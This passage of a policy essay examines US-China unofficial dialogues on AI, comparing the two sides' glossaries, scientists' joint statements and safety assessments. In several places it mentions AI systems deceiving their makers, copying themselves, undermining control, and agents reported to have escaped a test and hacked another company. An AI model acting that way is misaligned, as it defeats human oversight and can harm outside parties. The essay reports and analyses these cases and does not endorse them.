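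Xiao Qian has said that the dialogue met its original aim of building understanding and trust among the experts, but that tension between the governments made progress difficult and somewhat limited. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), Ryan Hass, director of the think tank's China centre, described the progress as jagged, because nothing seemed to happen in some meetings while the teams moved forward quickly in others. Both judgements concern the experts, not their governments. Nadim Rouhana wanted organisers of such talks to make this distinction.

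### The other series

According to Kimmel, the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI counted 12 Track 2 dialogues on AI between China and the West, a count that covers Europe as well as the United States. CISS and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a mediation group in Geneva, held four dialogues with European experts in 2024 and 2025.

AI is only part of the agenda in some US-China dialogue series. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025) came from the eighth round of a series that also discusses semiconductors. The Asia Society takes part in a Track 1.5 dialogue that began in 2023 and includes Chinese government agencies. AI was on the agenda at its third meeting, in Beijing in August 2026, according to MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026). In 2021 the Carnegie Endowment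 and the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies published a joint report on cyber threats to nuclear command systems. Jiang (2026) writes that Chinese strategists worry about such attacks because the attackers are hard to identify, which could lead to miscalculation in a crisis.

A dialogue series that met in Thailand in May 2024 shows more clearly how participants and officials work together. It took up AI in about 2018, before the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue began, and Jack Shanahan, the retired Air Force general, joined around 2020. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* reports that the American team met Pentagon officials before the meeting and planned to meet them again afterwards. A former senior American official who took part said that members also tell their old colleagues about the talks "over a beer". The American participants have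 a regular way to pass on what they learn, but they can only hope that the Chinese participants do the same.

In one exercise, a weapon from "Blue-Land" killed a pilot from "Green-Land" because its algorithm malfunctioned. The participants soon agreed that if the two countries were hostile, nobody would believe it was an accident. The former official thought this was a revelation to the Chinese participants, who had wanted to discuss general principles. Apologizing afterwards is easy and therefore unconvincing, so to be believed, a country has to show beforehand that it tests its weapons properly. The group then drafted standards for testing weapons and for investigating accidents in a way the other country could trust. The draft still had a large gap, because neither military is likely to let the other lead an investigation into its own accident.

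These talks were sometimes unfriendly. When the group discussed acceptable error rates, a Chinese official suggested that 75% safety would be enough. The Americans asked whether he would really accept a 25% risk of an accident, and he replied that the result might be one dead American. He may have been joking. The former official assumes that somebody at every meeting is collecting information for Chinese intelligence, and doesn't mind, because the American message may reach Beijing faster through an intelligence report.

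The European Leadership Network, a group of past and present European leaders and officials, commissioned written surveys, rather than holding meetings, to study Chinese, French, Russian and British expert thinking on AI in nuclear decisions. The US government's arms control bureau paid for the project, which includes *Chinese thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command* (2023). An American official could learn from the Russian survey what Russian specialists publish, but couldn't ask them about anything they left out.

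### Two glossaries instead of one

Early in the Brookings-Tsinghua talks, the teams found that they were using the same words for different things. Each team then wrote down what its own side means by the terms, rather than negotiating shared definitions as the five main nuclear powers did in a nuclear glossary that took about ten years. The American experts published their glossary through Brookings (2024) in August 2024, and the Chinese experts published theirs in CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024). At their twelfth meeting, in Munich in February 2025, the teams exchanged 20 terms for AI risks and defined nine of them, according to CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025).

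Neither glossary is official, but both draw heavily on official texts. The Americans quote Pentagon directives, and the Chinese quote military dictionaries, national standards, and a paper China submitted to the United Nations in 2022. The Chinese definition of loss of control comes from CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025). The Chinese views on strategic stability in the table come from a separate study of Chinese scholars, Brookings' *Chinese perspectives on strategic stability engagement with the United States*.

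| Term | American meaning | Chinese meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapon | A weapon that can choose and attack targets without further action by an operator once it is switched on, even if the operator can override it | Two classes. "Unacceptable" weapons are lethal, act without people for the whole mission, cannot be stopped, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways people cannot predict. "Acceptable" weapons may be highly autonomous but always stay under human control |
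| Loss of control | People cannot direct or oversee an AI system, for example because it deceives them or copies itself | An AI system does not work towards the goals people intended, or people cannot effectively oversee it and intervene |
| Strategic stability | A temporary condition in which neither side has a rational incentive to use military force first | Disputed. Some scholars mean that there is little incentive for nuclear attack or an arms race. Others treat nuclear weapons as one factor among many |

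A drone that finds and attacks enemy radars without human approval, but that its operator can call back, is an autonomous weapon under the American definition. It is not an "unacceptable" one under the Chinese definition, because the operator can stop it and it doesn't kill indiscriminately. If a Chinese diplomat offered to ban unacceptable autonomous weapons, an American negotiator who didn't know this might think that China was offering to give up the drone, and report a major concession to Washington. If the drone later appeared in a Chinese exercise, Washington would think that Beijing had cheated. The ban would in fact have covered very little, since few commanders want a weapon that they can't stop and that kills indiscriminately.

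If the operator could not call the drone back, it would fall between the two Chinese classes. It still wouldn't be indiscriminate, so a ban on unacceptable weapons would not cover it, but it would not stay under human control throughout, as an acceptable weapon must. A negotiator who had read the Chinese text would know to ask about such weapons.

The two sides also differ over "meaningful human control". The Chinese experts say it is not an official military term in China, and they take it to mean that a person confirms the target and approves the strike just before it happens. The Americans ask whether the operator made an informed decision, had enough information to judge whether the attack was lawful, was properly trained, and used a well-tested weapon. An American could argue that an officer who sends the drone to a known radar site has met these conditions, even if nobody approves the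 final attack. The Chinese experts would therefore ban fewer weapons but require more of the person using them. This difference could affect the oral understanding on military AI that Scott Bessent described in November 2026, because one government might think a human decision at launch is enough while the other expects one before every strike.

Li Qiang, a specialist in military law, wrote the Chinese text on loss of control. He found that Chinese literature had no established definition of the term for AI, so he put one together from a dictionary, a work on command systems, and China's national framework for AI safety. Before December 2025, Beijing had no settled position on what the term meant, so an American who asked a Chinese official about it and got a vague answer might have mistaken that for evasion.

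Li's definition of loss of control is wider than the American one. It covers a system that pursues the wrong goal even if engineers can easily switch it off. It also covers terrorists using an AI model to learn how to make chemical or nuclear weapons, which Americans would usually call misuse. Suppose Washington and Beijing promise to report every loss of control through their new incident channel. In one year, American companies find 50 AI agents pursuing goals that nobody gave them, and engineers quickly stop all but two. Using the American definition, Washington reports two incidents. If Beijing expected 50 and read about the other 48 in the press, it would conclude that the Americans were hiding accidents.

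Li also suggests borrowing two tests from international law for whether a state controls an armed group. The strict test, "effective control", requires the state to have ordered the particular act. The looser test, "overall control", requires only that the state support the group and help plan its operations. If an AI agent from an American military programme escaped and shut down the cranes at a Chinese port, an American lawyer could use the strict test to argue that the United States had not controlled the agent, while a Chinese lawyer could use the looser test to argue that it had. Negotiators can learn of this potential dispute from Li's text, but he does not say which test should apply.

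Both governments use the phrase "strategic stability", but it can mean different things to American and Chinese experts. Suppose the United States deploys AI that is better at finding Chinese missile launchers, and China responds by building more missiles. An American who follows the glossary could still call the situation stable, as long as neither side gains by attacking. A Chinese scholar who includes arms races in the definition would call it unstable. Another Chinese scholar, who applies the term to the whole relationship, might want to discuss that, and the American might think he was changing the subject. American usage has also changed. The American definition in the scientists' 2008 nuclear glossary still covered arms races.

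The American glossary's definition of "existential risk" can surprise Americans as well. Many AI researchers use the term for something that could end humanity or permanently ruin its future. The glossary sets the threshold at permanent harm to 20% of the world's people, or the loss of half the world's infrastructure or habitable land. The figures come from a book on Pentagon planning in the 1960s. An AI researcher and a defence official from the same country could therefore misunderstand each other over the term.

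China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* calls the glossary a modest contribution of the kind that survives political disruption because it is useful to both sides. That seems fair. The definitions require few resources and don't depend on goodwill, and officials can check most of them against the government documents the experts quote. But a glossary helps only if negotiators read it and want to be clear, and governments sometimes prefer a phrase that each can explain differently at home. The American definition of "strategic stability" had been public for over a year when the two governments adopted the term to describe their relationship in 2026.

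### Sarah Beran and the military contacts

China cut off military talks after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in August 2022. Sarah Beran, who was the senior China official on Biden's National Security Council in the period that followed, told NPR that the administration used Track 2 meetings to float ideas about how senior the officials in any new military talks should be and what they should discuss, then took those ideas into formal negotiations. Biden and Xi agreed to restore the talks at their summit in Woodside, California, in November 2023.

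Beran was in a good position to know what the White House did, and she claims only that it used the unofficial meetings, not that it needed them to succeed. But as the incoming president of a committee that runs several such meetings, she has an interest in their reputation. She also describes only the American side, so her account does not show whether the Chinese participants reported the ideas to their military, or whether Beijing accepted anything because of them.

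Military talks would probably have resumed without the unofficial meetings. China had also pulled back from contacts after NATO bombed its embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided in 2001, and contacts resumed both times. The 2023 summit also gave the two leaders a reason to announce something. The unofficial meetings are more likely to have affected the date, the rank of the officials or the agenda. Resuming talks even a few months earlier could matter, because the spy balloon incident happened while they were suspended.

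The episode was not directly about AI, and it isn't clear that it corrected a false belief. Washington knew that China had cut off the talks and why, and was uncertain only about what terms China would accept.

### Jack Shanahan and the nuclear statement

Shanahan makes a much stronger claim. Biden and Xi said in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and he says their statement was "only possible" because of years of quiet Track 2 talks on the subject.

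The dates are consistent with this. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams did not list the principle among their agreements in 2020, but Brookings reported in April 2024 that they shared it. The presidents endorsed it seven months later. Kahl pointed out the connection at the public discussion in January 2025 but did not say that the talks had caused the statement. Forrest, whose foundation helped to pay for the dialogue, said at the same event that the agreement came from the glossary. This is unlikely, because the glossary that the teams published in August 2024 defined no specifically nuclear terms.

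Shanahan and Forrest both have a stake in the talks they praise. Sun Chenghao, who also takes part in the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue, calls such talks an important supplementary channel in his essay for the CISS report of June 2026. But when he goes from the official meeting in Geneva to the presidents' statement, he gives Track 2 no credit for the statement. A Chinese scholar may find it wise to give the credit to his president, so this omission does not refute Shanahan, but the Chinese side of the story remains unconfirmed.

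Official channels could also have led to the same result. The Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review had already committed the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for decisions to use nuclear weapons, and Kimmel writes that the two governments worked on nuclear command and control in 2024. The statement required neither country to give up a weapon or accept an inspection, and few leaders would want to let a machine start a nuclear war. Washington needed no persuading, so if unofficial talks made a difference, it was probably in Beijing. The experts might have convinced Chinese officials that the proposal was not a trap, or shown the Americans what wording China could accept.

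"Only possible" is a strong claim. If, to use invented numbers, the chance of a statement by the end of 2024 was 50% with the dialogues and 30% without them, then 50 of every 100 cases with the dialogues would produce a statement. Assuming the dialogues never prevented one, 30 of those 50 would have happened anyway. The dialogues would have raised the chances considerably, but there would still be a 60% chance that this particular statement did not depend on them. Shanahan's wording would be right only if the chance without the dialogues were close to zero, which is hard to believe given the official work on the subject.

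An anonymous participant in the Thailand talks made the more cautious claim that, without Track 2 talks, AI probably would not have been among the seven main results the leaders announced at the 2023 summit. The participant said officials had to become comfortable with such a complicated subject before they could recommend it to their leaders. This account of how unofficial talks help is believable, and the Pentagon's meetings with participants lend it some support. But AI was already a major public issue by late 2023, a year after the release of ChatGPT, so the two presidents' advisers had little need for scholars to bring it to their attention.

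Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* credits the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue with helping to lay the groundwork for the official AI talks in Geneva in May 2024, which followed from that summit. A few weeks before the talks, Brookings suggested subjects for the governments to discuss, including accidental military escalation, AI-assisted attacks on hospitals and power grids, and faked videos of political leaders. Hass later called the talks, with their mismatched delegations, "shambolic". By then American and Chinese experts had spent more than four years learning what the other side wanted to talk about. Either the experts had not passed this on to the officials who planned the talks, or the officials had not used it.

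## What do scientists' joint statements and shared assessments add?

Officials who were not at a private meeting have to rely on someone else's account of it, but since 2023 American, Chinese and other scientists have also published documents on AI that any official can read. In joint statements, they tell governments what they fear and what they want done, and in research agendas they list the safety problems that still need solving. Larger groups of experts have written common assessments, which review the evidence on what AI can do and what harm it may cause. A government mostly learns about the signatories from a joint statement, but it can learn about the technology from an agenda or an assessment.

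### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Four computer scientists started the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in October 2023: Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University. Bengio and Yao have both won the Turing Award, the top prize in computer science. The Safe AI Forum, which organises the meetings, takes no money from corporate AI laboratories, according to the project's website, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*. By June 2026 the group had met five times and issued a statement each time.

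| Meeting | Main requests | Some of the signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Near Oxford, October 2023 | Registration of the most capable models, outside audits, and immediate shutdown of any system that crosses a red line | The four founders; Max Tegmark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Red lines against AI that copies or improves itself without approval, seeks power, helps design weapons of mass destruction, carries out damaging cyberattacks on its own, or deceives its makers about these abilities | Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate; Fu Ying; the head of the Chinese laboratory Zhipu; ByteDance's head of research |
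| Venice, September 2024 | Joint plans for AI emergencies, proof of safety before release, and research into verifying what developers and states claim | Mary Robinson, former president of Ireland; Zhipu's chief scientist; a researcher at Anthropic |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Safety checks before and after release, red lines that others can verify, and AI that is safe by design | Hinton; Fu Ying; Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to Elon Musk's company xAI; a co-founder of the Chinese company Stepfun |
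| London, April 2026 | Protection of critical infrastructure, national capacity to test models, and binding rules on when to delay a release | The four founders |

Some of the requests are specific. IDAIS (2023) called on companies to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) proposed funds for research into ways to check a developer's test results and, eventually, another state's claims about its large training runs. If that research succeeds, governments will have evidence they can check, which a private denial does not give them.

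The signatories' main worry has changed over time. In 2023 they wrote that future systems might escape human control. In Shanghai they wrote that some existing systems could already undermine their makers' control and tended to do so. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) interprets this change as greater urgency. The London signatories concentrated on terrorists, criminals and lone individuals, as the full text in Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) shows. They expected such people to gain some state-level hacking abilities within a year, and said the United States and China had a particular responsibility to prevent it. Rivals can discuss this more easily because each can believe that the other also doesn't want a criminal gang to shut down its hospitals.

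One red line in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) was that no AI system should be able to carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own. Two years later, the scientists wrote in the London text that some systems could already carry out attacks that used to take specialists weeks. No government had agreed to enforce the red line, so companies could approach or cross it without breaking any agreement.

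In *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, Nathan Gardels compares the dialogues to Pugwash and calls the Venice statement the first consensus between leading Eastern and Western scientists on regulating AI as a global public good. But the scientists had already called AI safety a global public good in 2023, and Gardels is not a neutral judge, since he co-founded the Berggruen Institute, which hosted the Venice meeting. Much of Pugwash's persuading over missile defence happened in private, outside the main conferences, which suggests that the talks around an IDAIS meeting may also matter more than the statement it produces.

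### What a signature shows

Organisers of a dialogue on extreme risks naturally invite scientists who worry about them. Suppose two countries each have 1,000 senior AI scientists, and that 60% of them fear loss of control in one country but only 5% in the other. The less worried country still has 50 such scientists, more than enough for a delegation of 20. Both delegations would sign the same statement, and an official who read it could not tell which country was more worried. Signatures therefore can't show how common a view is in a country, only that some of its most eminent scientists hold it. That is still enough to refute the claim that nobody in China takes loss of control seriously.

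A signature also commits the signatory to very little. Zhang Peng, the head of Zhipu, signed the Beijing statement, which sets a red line against AI improving itself without human approval and help. Yet jacquesthibs reported that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". This would not necessarily cross the red line, because Zhipu's staff could approve each round of training. But an American official who read Zhang's signature as a promise to avoid self-improving AI would have been wrong.

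Many of the Chinese signatories work for state universities or institutes, and Fu Ying is a former vice foreign minister. Beijing could have stopped them from signing or punished them for it, so their signatures are fairly good evidence that the Chinese state tolerates these views, though not that it shares them. An American professor needs nobody's permission to sign, so Beijing can learn almost nothing about Washington from her signature. The dialogues' website lists nobody with a current US government post among the signatories of the first three statements.

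The Chinese IDAIS signatories do more than repeat official policy. They joined the other signatories in asking for outside audits and a fixed share of research budgets, which a government might find inconvenient. By contrast, when a group of Chinese scientific associations issued its own initiative in April 2026, its statement credited China with consistently balancing development and security, according to China Daily.

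Scientists can agree on a text while disagreeing about what it means. The Venice signatories wrote that AI able to match or surpass human intelligence was likely in the coming decades and that many experts expected it imminently. Zhang Ya-Qin, who signed this, said in a December 2025 lecture that artificial general intelligence was 15 to 20 years away, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. Someone who expects it next year could sign the same sentence. A government deciding how much to spend on emergency plans now would need to know which of them is right. The signatories may not have agreed on money either. In the version Gardels printed, the proposed research funds should reach a third of AI research spending, while the IDAIS statement has only "a significant fraction".

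Scientists' priorities may also differ from those of governments. Before the United Nations' first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva in July 2026, the organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions. Most groups ranked safety first. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, meaning help for countries that lack the skills and computing power to use AI. This suggests that safety scientists are a poor guide to what governments want, although the submissions came from governments around the world and don't show what the American or Chinese government thinks.

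Even a government's own signature can mislead. The United States and China both signed a declaration on "safe, trustworthy, and robust" AI at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. At the same summit, the White House adviser Michael Kratsios rejected any form of global governance for AI, according to The Brussels Times' *Dozens of countries, including Belgium, sign 'safe, trustworthy and robust' AI statement*. The declaration was not binding, so he could support it while opposing the global governance that some readers hoped it would lead to.

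### The Singapore Consensus

In April 2025 Singapore brought together AI researchers, officials and company staff to agree on research priorities. More than 100 experts from 11 countries contributed to the resulting agenda, the Singapore Consensus. In *Strengthening global AI Safety*, officials from Singapore describe the agenda's three parts: measuring how likely and severe a harm is, building systems that behave as intended, and monitoring them and stepping in once they are in use.

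The participants met again in May 2026 and published a new version in July. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) made society's ability to withstand AI failures and misuse a fourth part of the agenda, because prevention alone had not stopped a growing number of incidents. It also gave more attention to models that anyone can download, which it estimated were 3 to 12 months behind the best closed models, and to models that can tell when they are being tested. A companion report sets out ten principles for AI agents, such as giving an agent only the access it needs and making sure people can interrupt it.

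The contributors include people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei, all writing as individuals. They also include staff from government bodies in Britain, Japan, South Korea and the European Union, and from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under China's industry ministry. No one from a US government body is listed.

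An American official who thinks "AI safety" in Beijing means only censorship could learn from this document that Chinese engineers helped write an agenda covering loss of control, dangerous biology and faulty safety tests. For each principle on agents, the companion report describes the relevant rules in the United States, China, Singapore and the European Union, so an official can compare them without relying on a participant's memory of a meeting.

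The agenda is weaker evidence of what either country intends. Casper and Mindermann argue that agreeing on research priorities puts the parties at little or no competitive disadvantage, which helps explain why so many rivals could agree. But a company that planned to neglect safety could accept the agenda just as easily. Casper and Mindermann also note that developers could have prevented many recent incidents with methods they already had, and that they need stronger incentives to use them, which more research will not provide.

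### Writing papers together

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes coordination from collaboration. Parties coordinate when they agree on a view or a goal and then work separately, as the signatories of a joint statement do, and they collaborate when they do the work together.

American and Chinese scientists write more AI papers together than researchers from any other two countries, according to Bucknall and colleagues. In AI safety, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the Americans' most frequent foreign partner and has stayed ahead since. But most American safety papers have no foreign co-author. The comparison leaves out 2023 and 2024 because the data were incomplete, so it can't show whether joint work has survived the worsening rivalry over AI. Some of the joint papers may come from Chinese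 scientists in America writing with former classmates, in which case they would reflect personal ties more than contact between institutions.

Joint work can reveal things that a signed statement about the dangers of AI cannot. Suppose an American and a Chinese laboratory test the same downloadable model to see whether it can copy itself to another computer. The Americans report that it succeeded in 5 of 100 attempts, and the Chinese report 40. If they had worked separately, the Chinese might suspect the Americans of playing down the danger, and the Americans might think the Chinese were careless. Working together, they compare records and find that the Americans stopped each attempt after an hour, while the Chinese allowed ten. When both allow ten hours, both get about 40. Each laboratory now knows how the other runs its tests and that the other was not hiding anything, and both trust the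 result.

Collaboration is also harder to fake. A laboratory with no real safety team can easily sign a statement, but it can't produce working tests and sensible answers to technical questions for a year. The partners still learn mostly about each other. A good Chinese safety team shows that its laboratory takes the work seriously, but not that the laboratory's managers will delay a release because of the team's findings. Some subjects are also too sensitive to share.

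### The International AI Safety Report and the UN panel

Governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in Britain asked for a regular scientific review of advanced AI, which Bengio chairs. The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), drew on more than 100 experts. An advisory panel with one member from each of 29 countries, the UN, the European Union and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development commented on the drafts. The writers decided the final content and made no policy recommendations.

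China nominated a panel member, and Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin were senior advisers. The United States nominated no one to the panel, although it had backed the first edition. Researchers from Stanford, Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology still helped write the report, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft sent comments. The report therefore draws on a lot of American expertise, but an American negotiator is not obliged to accept it as a starting point. The British government's AI Security Institute provided the secretariat, which may also make the report seem less neutral to Chinese officials than to British ones.

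The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a more political history. Three UN bodies reviewed more than 2,600 candidates, according to Particle's *UN General Assembly Approves 40-Member AI Panel Over U.S. Objection*. Secretary-General António Guterres then proposed 40 people to serve for three years in a personal capacity, and the General Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2 on 12 February 2026. United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026) records that the United States and Paraguay voted against, and that the American delegate called the panel a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. China's delegate wanted the panel to treat capacity-building as a core issue. Ukraine abstained because Russia's nominee helped manage a state-owned bank.

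Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026) summarises the preliminary report that the panel published on 1 July 2026, after only a few months of work. According to the report, the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in the world's leading clusters, and in 2025 it produced more than half of the significant new models. These figures might calm an American official who fears that China has already overtaken the United States, if he is willing to read a document his government opposed. But military AI is outside the panel's mandate, so its members can't help governments judge each other's weapons. AP (2026) reported that Guterres wanted the panel mainly to let countries with less technical capacity take part on an equal footing, which is a different task from correcting two leading powers' errors about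 each other.

Annual reviews also go out of date quickly. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. In April Bengio and the other London signatories wrote that the best systems could do coding work in hours that would take expert teams weeks. The two claims are compatible, because a system may sometimes complete a long task but only complete short ones reliably. But an official who read only the first would have a very different idea of what a rival's AI can do than one who read only the second.

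Many of the same people are involved in these documents, so an official who finds the same warning in several of them should not count each one as separate evidence. Bengio helped to found IDAIS, chairs the safety report and sits on the committee that steers the Singapore Consensus. Nine of that committee's 14 members have taken part in IDAIS. The UN panel is a better check on this network. Its two Chinese members, Wang Jian and Song Haitao, did not sign any of the first three IDAIS statements, and Concordia AI describes them as mainly interested in applying AI and building capacity. The panel still listed loss of control among the dangers of AI agents, which is stronger evidence than another statement from the same signatories would be.

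### Have governments adopted the scientists' ideas?

Scientists who don't represent their colleagues may still change the debate at home if officials respect them. The IDAIS founders have had unusual access in China. After the meetings in Beijing and Shanghai, the scientists presented their statements to senior Chinese officials. The organisers say that officials in Beijing "expressed enthusiasm", but hosts can do that without committing to anything. In July 2025 Hinton and Yao also met Chen Jining, the party secretary of Shanghai and one of the Politburo's 24 members. The official accounts of the meeting do not specify which risks they discussed.

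The best evidence of influence comes from people who attended the dialogues and hold positions in China. Two researchers from Shanghai AI Lab signed the Venice statement. In July 2025 the laboratory published a framework for managing severe risks, written with Concordia AI. It covers most of the dangers in the Beijing red lines, including self-copying, deception, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. The laboratory then tested 18 models against it. Its director, Zhou Bowen, attended the Shanghai dialogue and since March 2026 has chaired the group that drafts China's national AI safety standards. At the group's first meeting, he told members to anticipate frontier risks. He might have done all this without IDAIS, since he had proposed his own red lines in 2024. That was after the Beijing statement, but many laboratories were proposing red lines that year.

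Evidence from Chinese leaders' speeches is weaker. In July 2026 Xi called for early warning, emergency response and measures to "forestall loss of control", according to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection of quotations compiled by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that campaigns on AI risk. The IDAIS signatories had used similar language. But Premier Li Qiang had already said in 2025 that people should always control AI, and Concordia AI found that message very close to his 2024 one. Chinese leaders also had their own advisers. One of them, Zheng Nanning, briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025 and warned publicly three months later that self-improving AI could exceed human control.

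In Washington, the closest match to what the scientists requested is the channel for reporting AI incidents that Trump and Xi agreed on in September 2026. Two years earlier, the Venice signatories had asked national authorities to coordinate on incidents. But in July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test and hacked another company, and Anthropic and Meta revealed similar cases. These incidents are enough to explain the channel, even if the scientists had no influence on it.

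Other governments went further on 21 September 2026, when Singapore, the European Union and 19 other countries called for international standards, ways to verify them, and meetings of governments when AI systems pass certain levels of capability. They also wanted to explore creating a new international institution. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* reports that these governments cited the recent incidents and warnings from leading scientists and executives. Their requests closely resemble those of the Venice signatories, but neither the United States nor China joined the call.

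Beijing did respond that month to warnings from individual American researchers. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had recently left Anthropic, said that AI could kill humanity by the end of the decade, and Evan Hubinger, who still worked there, put the risk above 10%. A week later the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that China had noted such remarks and that countries should quickly strengthen safeguards to stop AI "getting out of control", according to PTI's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). He also repeated China's position that the UN should have the main role in governing AI.

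## What can civil society groups do that scientists and former officials cannot?

The Chinese foreign ministry was responding to public remarks by two Americans, so nobody had to pass them on to Beijing. Much of civil society's work on AI happens in the open like this. Scientists and former officials who meet in private can inform the people in the room and perhaps a few officials they know. A campaign group, charity or independent institute can also reach newspaper readers, legislators, and governments that were not invited to the meeting. It usually knows less about the technology than the scientists and less about how a ministry works than the former officials.

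### Explaining the Chinese debate

An American official who can't read Chinese depends on others to choose the Chinese texts that matter and explain them. Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, has done this in an English newsletter since 2023. In the first issue, *AI Safety in China #1*, it described itself as a social enterprise that no government or political group funds. It had published 31 regular briefs by the end of October 2026. It also writes a yearly report and tests advanced models.

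Three days after the Chinese foreign ministry announced official talks on AI in May 2026, AI Safety in China summarised what Chinese experts had written around the time of Trump's visit, noting that their views were not official policy but helped to shape the debate. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations argued that only China and the United States had the capacity to lead the world towards effective rules, while Cai Cuihong of Fudan University warned against a closed club of a few technological powers. A reader in Washington could see from the summary that Beijing's advisers had not settled how far the two countries should act without others.

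Civil society groups can publish newsletters that follow a debate for years, while a scientist back from a meeting can describe what a dozen people thought that weekend. Anyone who reads Chinese can check a newsletter's summaries against the originals. Newsletters are also a quick way to correct mistakes. After China proposed export controls on AI technology in October 2026, Concordia AI ran a headline in its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, describing the proposal as "not the end of open weight", meaning that Chinese companies could still publish models for anyone to download. Someone who had seen only the words "export controls" might easily have assumed that they couldn't.

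But the translator chooses what to translate. Concordia AI promotes international cooperation, and all the experts in its May summary favoured some form of it, so readers can't tell from the summary how many Chinese experts oppose cooperation. Concordia also described the China Institutes as an old and respected think tank without adding that foreign analysts generally link them to the Ministry of State Security. An American official would want to know about that link, partly because it makes the essay better evidence of what the security services are willing to see published.

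China Media Project, another interpreter, makes different choices. *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) supports dialogue on catastrophic risks but warns that the Communist Party's goals tightly constrain Chinese companies and scientists, and that parts of the state's idea of safety are unsafe by the standards of freer societies. It makes sense to read both China Media Project and Concordia AI. To its credit, Concordia AI also publishes worrying news. In May 2026 it reported that models' safeguards against misuse were improving but that their safety against loss of control had stagnated.

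### Bernie Sanders and two Chinese experts

Translation mostly serves specialists. On 29 April 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders tried to reach a wider audience by livestreaming a panel of about 75 minutes from the Capitol. Max Tegmark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and David Krueger of the University of Montreal took part, and two Chinese experts joined online: Xue Lan of Tsinghua University and Zeng Yi, who heads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. Xue chairs China's national expert committee on AI governance, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026).

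The panel let the American public hear Chinese experts directly, as charities that campaign on AI risk try to do. Tegmark founded one such charity, the Future of Life Institute. Sanders is a legislator, however, so the panel was not strictly a civil society event.

Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation* contains the transcript. Zeng said that nobody had scientific evidence that superintelligence could be kept safe, or a practical method for doing so, and that perfectly safe AI might be mathematically impossible. Xue explained that China writes its rules quickly, accepts that they will have gaps, and fixes them later, and he said the system still had weaknesses. When Sanders asked about children, Zeng described new rules from ten Chinese ministries on AI that imitates human company. An American who believed that China had no AI rules,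 or that nobody there worried about the technology, could have learned otherwise in little more than an hour.

However, the viewers had no way to check what they heard. Xue mentioned voluntary safety commitments that Chinese companies had signed in Shanghai in 2025. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* points out that DeepSeek was missing from that round, which Xue did not mention. None of the Chinese companies that signed earlier commitments in Seoul had fulfilled them, and compliance elsewhere was patchy too. A specialist in the room could have asked about this, but Sanders, whose main interest was in warning Americans about AI, did not.

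The two experts' remarks, like the signatures on a joint statement, are weak evidence of how common their worries are in China. Information also flowed mainly one way, and it's hard to imagine a member of China's legislature livestreaming a session with foreign critics of Chinese AI companies. Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance (2026) did publish an account, which called the event a joint warning, but the transcript shows more disagreement than that. Zeng told Krueger he saw the future very differently, and thought a superintelligence might turn out deeply altruistic if people first learned to treat other species better.

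### Pressure on several governments at once

Sanders and his guests could only ask for cooperation, but some campaigns put a specific demand to many governments and record which ones refuse. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations that began work in 2013, wants a treaty on weapons that choose and attack targets without meaningful human control. The main talks on such weapons, in Geneva, work by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement. Campaigners therefore encouraged friendly governments to take the subject to the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough. In December 2023 the Assembly passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4. The United States voted in favour, Russia voted against, and China abstained.

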